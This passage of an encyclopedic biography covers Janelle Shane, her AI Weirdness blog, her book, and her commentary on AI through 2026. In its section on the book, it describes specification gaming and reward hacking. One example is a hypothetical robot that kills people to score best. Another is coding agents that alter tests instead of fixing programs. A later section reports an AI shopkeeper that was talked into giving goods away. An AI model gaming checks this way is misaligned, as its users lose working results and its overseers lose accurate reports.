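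By then the blog had its present name. It was still called Lewisandquark when UC San Diego wrote about it on 15 September 2017, and the American Mathematical Society used the new name on 9 July 2018, so the change came between those dates. The O'Reilly biography, for a conference in 2018, also calls it AIweirdness.com. The old posts moved with the blog, so 2013 pictures of dust now appear under the heading "AI Weirdness".

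### One output in a hundred

Shane told Neely-Cohen that she publishes perhaps one in a hundred of the networks' outputs on the blog, and puts her choices "in a very specific order" so that she has something interesting to say about them. She said that a complete list of a hundred thousand generated paint colours would be boring, and that it takes human creativity to make it worth reading.

She makes other choices before that. She picks the data set and the stage of training, and she sets what programmers call the temperature. If the network gives character $i$ the score $y_i$, the program picks it with probability

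$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T=1$. At 0.6, the setting she used for "Sheet Pepper", the less likely one drops to about 2.5%. Low temperatures give safe and repetitive text, and high ones give more variety and more mistakes. The same trained network can therefore look dull or unhinged, depending on a number that the user types in.

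The posts are therefore a poor guide to how often a network does something. If one paint name in a hundred is funny, Shane can fill a list of twenty by generating about two thousand. The list would look the same if half the names were funny. Axios' *Odd, funny and scary words by a machine* (2018) raised this point about titles she had generated from theses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The titles reflected what MIT students write about, with many mentions of "control" and the tokamak, a fusion device the university used to run. They also reflected Shane's sense of humour, since she was trying to be funny.

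In Recursor.tv's *Janelle Shane and the Art of Neural Network Science*, Shane described her work as closer to art and literature than to science. She said she was looking for mistakes, not doing systematic experiments or trying to improve the algorithms. Karpathy and colleagues, by contrast, scored their networks on about 300,000 characters of unseen text, without anyone selecting the good parts.

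Some of her findings don't depend on which samples she chose, however. A network that produces "ooi eb d1ec" would practically never write a complete recipe by luck, so the samples from successive stages show that it learned. Shane also sometimes described the output as a whole. In March 2017, in the AI Weirdness post *Three bad recipes generated by neural network*, she reported that the network hadn't produced a single good recipe and that very few were even technically doable. Her summary is better evidence of the network's ability than the three recipes below it, although she gave no count.

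Her claims about what the mistakes reveal are harder to assess. In a remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, she called the failures "a window into the inner structure of things" and compared them to optical illusions, which give clues about how our eyes and brains process what we see. The comparison is good for recurring mistakes, such as the chopped and sifted liquids, because they show something the network consistently fails to learn. It is weaker for a single brilliant line, because optical illusions are useful to science when they work on most people nearly every time, and one output picked from a hundred may be an accident.

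Shane told Recursor.tv she was surprised that the network trained on pickup lines had managed to "extract meaning" from such awful material. But the line about looking like a thing could easily come from joining two common phrases with a very vague noun in between, and Shane and her readers may have supplied most of the sweetness themselves. This explanation would also fit better with her March 2016 remark that the recipe network had no idea what its words meant.

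By 2018 people had started to write fake computer output. In June the comedian Keaton Patti posted a script for an Olive Garden commercial and said he had forced a bot to watch over 1,000 hours of the restaurant chain's advertisements. Many similar jokes circulated. The American Mathematical Society's *Return of the Bots* (2018) credits Shane with explaining how different these jokes are from actual neural network output. Her posts had made the comparison easy because they included many misspelled and half-finished lines that a comedy writer would leave out.

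## Author, speaker and commentator on AI, 2019 to 2026

### The talk and the book

In April 2019 Shane gave a talk at the TED conference called "The danger of AI is weirder than you think", and some months later she posted the video on AI Weirdness. Fast Company put her on its list of the most creative people in business that year. On 5 November Voracious published *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a 272-page introduction to machine learning with Shane's own cartoons.

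In both the talk and the book, Shane argued that a narrow program that does exactly what someone asked for is a nearer danger than the machine clever enough to rebel that people who worry about AI often picture. Her reason was that people rarely manage to ask for everything they want. Researchers call the result specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal goal it was given without doing what its designers wanted. Goodman's molecule, with all its atoms at one point, was an early case she knew of.

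Her example in the talk is a program that has to build a robot out of parts and get it from point A to point B. The program stacks the parts into a tower, which falls over and lands on B. At the same conference, Shane tried her own "classic machine learning reward function hack" in a robot workshop run by the inventor Simone Giertz.

The book has a darker example, about a robot that must keep people out of a dangerous hallway during a fire. Shane imagines evolving it in a simulation with a genetic algorithm. Suppose there are 50 people and the fitness function is

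$$F = -n$$

where $n$ is the number who enter the hallway. The first robots behave at random, and perhaps 40 people walk past a typical one, for a score of −40. One robot happens to stop in the doorway and gets in the way, which scores −10, so the algorithm keeps it and makes altered copies. Sooner or later a copy appears that kills everyone before they reach the door. It scores 0, the highest score possible, and from then on the search has nothing left to improve. An onlooker would think the robot had turned against people, when it had simply done best on the only thing the programmer measured.

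The obvious repair is to subtract points for each person the robot injures. At 100 points per person, a robot that kills 50 people loses 5,000 points, so standing in the doorway again scores higher. But each repair covers only the cases the programmer has thought of. If the program counts only injuries the robot itself inflicts, a robot that locks everyone inside the burning room also scores 0.

This warning has held up well. Researchers usually call the same behaviour reward hacking when a system learns from rewards, and they have often seen it in coding agents, models that write and run programs by themselves. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests sometimes alters the tests instead of fixing the program.

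One principle in Shane's book, that AIs don't understand the problems people want them to solve, fits the hallway robot better than it fits agents that alter tests. These agents can often explain, when asked, that the user wanted a working program, so ignorance of the task can't be the only reason they cheat. Another of her principles, that AIs take the path of least resistance to their goal, describes them better.

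Shortcuts can also come from the training examples. Shane retells the story, which may be a legend, of a program that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A better documented case is the 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. Shane attributed the crash partly to training for motorways, where a car mostly encounters trucks from behind, so the side of one was unfamiliar. She was sceptical about self-driving cars in general, and about using AI to find hate speech online.

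Kevin O'Kelly reviewed the book for the Christian Science Monitor in April 2020, under the headline "Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go". He found it "eye-opening" and fun, and took comfort from Shane's case that AI wasn't about to take people's jobs. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch also recommends the book, but warns that it "may not exactly reassure you", in an endorsement Shane quotes on the *Book* page of her website. McCulloch's judgement has aged better, because the book's reassurance about jobs, unlike its account of badly chosen goals, depended on what AI could do in 2019.

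### Views from 2020

Shane gave her fullest account of her opinions to Penumbric the following year. By then, text generators could write coherent, grammatical text and did quite well on trivia, such as naming the first president of the United States. But when she asked how many eyes a horse has, one answer was three, "two in front and one in back". She explained that training rewards the generator for sounding right, which is different from being right.

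The average loss from her char-rnn days shows why. Take a sentence of 40 characters that gives a date in millions of years. Suppose the network is certain of every character except one digit, where it gives "1" and "5" an even chance. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{\ln 2}{40} \approx 0.017$$

which is tiny. It would lose exactly as much by hesitating between "grey" and "gray". Training of this kind therefore puts very little pressure on the network to get the date right.

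Shane's own example of such a mistake was wrong. She described a generator that put the origin of whales at 50 million years ago, and said the true figure was more like 10 million. Palaeontologists date the earliest whales to about 50 million years ago, so the generator was correct. Her error doesn't undermine her argument, but it shows that listeners can't easily tell whether a fluent statement is true, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

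Training has changed since then. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and there the reward does depend on being right. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects a proof that only sounds right, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

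Shane believed that a program trained to imitate human decisions will imitate the unfair ones too. She pointed out that software can discriminate by race even when its data doesn't include race, though companies often claim it can't. It can use postcodes to guess race, and training reinforces this if it makes the program's predictions match past human decisions more closely. Amazon had dropped a hiring program that marked down women's applications. The program's data didn't state which candidates were women, but it detected clues in their hobbies and choice of words.

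She advised developers to assume that the bias is there and look for it by running many test cases and comparing the results between groups. The developers of a loan program could then edit the training data so that two groups that deserve equal treatment have equal numbers of approvals. She thought hiring was harder because the clues are scattered through the whole application. By the time of a later Scientific American interview, *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, which also ran in a special edition in March 2025, she thought extra training had removed much of the "surface nastiness". The biased text that the models had learned from and its measurable effects had not changed.

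She also wanted bots to be identified as bots, partly out of concern for staff. Customers who think they are swearing at a machine may be swearing at a person who is trying to help them. Some companies had also sold a supposed AI that secretly passed the work to people, who then saw customers' bank details. The European Union adopted a similar rule in its AI Act of 2024, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

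### The forecast about human-level AI

In the same 2020 interview, Shane said she expected AI to remain simple and narrow "for the foreseeable future". She thought a machine as intelligent or self-aware as a person was many decades or even hundreds of years away, and gave two reasons. First, people compare the number of artificial neurons with the number in a brain, although a single biological neuron does the work of several artificial ones and brains use chemical signals that nobody fully understands. Second, people misjudge which tasks are hard. They were amazed when computers played chess and assumed that answering the phone would be easy, but computers were still bad at it.

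She was relieved, because she thought building such a machine would be wrong, mostly for the machine's sake rather than because of danger to humans. She said someone would make it to profit from it or study it, which "doesn't sound very fair to this person that's just been created".

Six years later, the forecast looks badly wrong. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR put the limit for the best models at about one hour, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if the trends continued, but also that they might not.

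METR's tasks mostly involve software and don't test for self-awareness, so the longest version of Shane's forecast could still come true, but her expectation that AI would stay simple has already failed. Her argument about neurons shows that copying a brain would be very difficult, not that a program needs to copy a brain to do a brain's work. Her other reason, that people can't tell which tasks are hard for a computer, counts against any confident forecast, including hers. If she is right about that, AI's failure at phone calls in 2020 was weak evidence of how well it would do at mathematics in 2026.

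Shane doesn't appear to have publicly given a new date since. Her later comments are about reliability, and she told Scientific American that the mistakes were the same kinds as at the very beginning.

### Chatbots and image generators

When people began to argue that a chatbot must be sentient because it could describe being sentient, Shane asked GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in 2020, to answer questions as if it were secretly a squirrel, and it did so convincingly. She told Scientific American that describing the experience of being a squirrel doesn't make a program a squirrel, so describing the experience of being a conscious AI doesn't prove that it is one. This shows that a program's descriptions of itself are poor evidence of consciousness, though it doesn't rule out that a program could be conscious. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, she tried to make it play a squirrel too,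 and discussed the results in Marketplace's *With modern chatbots, AI weirdness reaches new heights* (2023).

Made-up facts mattered more once companies offered chatbots as search tools. In an early 2023 post on AI Weirdness, Shane tested the new chat feature of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology. When it made up an AI Weirdness post about the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, she challenged it. The same year she had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard draw pictures with keyboard characters and rate their own work. On her blog, she described the results as another example of answers that "merely sound correct". Chatbots still invent things, though less often than in 2023.

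Shane liked to look for AI failures in situations slightly different from a system's training data. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube and, among other tests, nudged the cube with a toy giraffe, which the researchers called the plush giraffe perturbation. The hand kept hold of the cube. Shane proposed that every paper on machine learning should include a giraffe test. In 2023 a zoo in Tennessee announced the birth of a giraffe with no spots, which provided such a test for programs that label images. There were hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes on the internet, and the programs described the calf as spotted. Shane thought such glitches were important because they can reveal that a program is assuming a giraffe has spots rather than looking at its coat, which pictures of ordinary giraffes can't reveal.

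Shane said in *Scientific American* that generative AI is a bad choice for anything where the correct answer is important. She had seen AI-written guides to mushroom hunting that gave dangerous advice, and admitted she hadn't predicted that people would sell such books. Her rule is now too broad, because AI can be useful for work that depends on correct answers if there is a way to catch its mistakes. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and programmers, who rely on AI every day, can run the code. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, writes that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025. Shane herself praised the use of AI in drug discovery because researchers test its suggestions in the laboratory. Her rule still makes sense for people who can't check the answer, such as a reader using one of the mushroom guides outdoors.

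In 2024 Shane turned to AI-generated images in the AI Weirdness post *An exercise in frustration*. It began with an anonymous story about an art director who had hired people to make images with AI and found that they couldn't make small corrections. Shane tried making such corrections with ChatGPT4, which used the image generator DALL-E 3. She asked for a closed box with a tyrannosaurus hidden inside, then selected part of the box and asked for a warning label with the dinosaur's silhouette. The first silhouette had a skinny neck. She asked for a heavier head, then a lighter jaw, then a better position, and after four edits the dinosaur had become a blob.

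When Shane let ChatGPT change the whole picture, it drew a much better dinosaur, but on a different crate in a slightly different room, above the misspelled word "Tyrannosauris". She also had trouble revising a picture of a giraffe in a baking contest. ChatGPT drew more pies the more she asked for a single one, and when she asked for heavy rain outside the tent, it drew a clear starry night. She concluded that every revision either starts over or makes things worse.

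A few conversations can't show how often this happened, but the pattern was consistent across her examples. The pattern is much less true of newer tools. A March 2025 update to *AI is WEIRD* (2023), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, notes that ChatGPT had received a new image generator, which OpenAI advertised as precise and accurate. These newer generators can work from the existing picture and often change one detail while keeping most of the rest. User complaints, such as *Why do AI models sometimes fail to follow instructions accurately*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, suggest that some unwanted changes remain.

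Shane also objected in the 2024 post that image generators compete directly with the artists whose work companies used to train them, without permission or payment, and that they have a large environmental footprint. These objections would apply however good the pictures were. She advised anyone who wanted more than cheap filler to hire a real artist. The post was less reassuring than O'Kelly had found her book, although Shane still thought artists did better work.

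In late 2025 she wrote *When a chatbot runs your store*, an AI Weirdness post about Claude, the AI agent Anthropic had put in charge of its company shop that June, with a human to stock the shelves. She described how Claude gave discounts to anyone who argued for them, sold tungsten cubes at a huge loss, and told a customer that it was waiting at the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to about $750. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried an updated version and talked it into giving away everything, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

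Shane compared language models to improvising actors. A model follows its instructions only while doing so is the most likely next line of the script, and a room full of reporters can easily change the script. She didn't expect the problem to go away, because it is "pretty fundamental to how large language models work". That may be too pessimistic, since further training changes which line is most likely and can make a model much harder to talk out of its role, even though it still works by prediction. Progress in coding agents doesn't prove her wrong, because a programmer usually wants the agent to succeed, while the reporters were trying to make it fail.

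### Small networks and lasers

By then Shane was posting less about new models. The blog directory ooh.directory lists 23 *AI Weirdness* posts in 2022, 44 in 2023 and 16 in 2024, though it may have missed some. A reader suggested in *The Tragedy of the Slop* (2025) that this was because the technology and its misuse had advanced so far that they were no longer funny.

Shane complained that text generators had become too sensible. Every October since 2019 she has published a list of drawing prompts called Botober. At first she used the most advanced generators available. She found 2023 one of the hardest years, and for 2024 she went back to lists from much smaller models. In AI Weirdness' *Botober 2025* (2025) she returned to char-rnn, the program from her first recipe experiments. She trained it on about 800 old jelly recipes, and it produced a "One Banana Salad" with no bananas.

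For 2026, Shane tried a modern model again. She writes in *Giddy up, it's Botober 2026* (Shane, 2026) that she gave up on Google's Gemma 3 after it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She then trained char-rnn on 42,000 racehorse names on a laptop instead, and it generated "Lady Attackpot", "Speed Puddin" and "Swinging Bedchin".

That was one of six posts in September 2026, a quick pace by recent standards, and the first four were about lasers. One of these ranked the characters in the cartoon *Steven Universe*, who are living gemstones, by whether their gems would work in a laser. In *Laser Light Cannon*, posted on 6 November, Shane (2026) reviewed a weapon from the same series. The heroes find it without a lens cap at the back of a storage unit, drop it, drag it along a road behind a van and set it up on a beach. Shane objected to all of this, pointing out that dust on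 the lens burns into the surface when the laser fires and that the shaking was worse than most aerospace equipment has to withstand.

Then the cannon won't start, and Steven hangs on to its side, thumps it and pleads with it. Shane recognized this from the laboratory. Lasers that produce very short pulses, like those she used at Michigan State and St Andrews, need many wavelengths to operate together in the cavity. If one wavelength dominates, the scientist has to disturb the laser until the others can operate too, which with older models often means jolting a mirror repeatedly. She wrote that people who do this for long enough become superstitious and start to believe it works better with the left hand or a certain phrase. The cannon fires just as Steven says the right words, and everyone in the cartoon assumes the words did it, but Shane thought it was probably chance.
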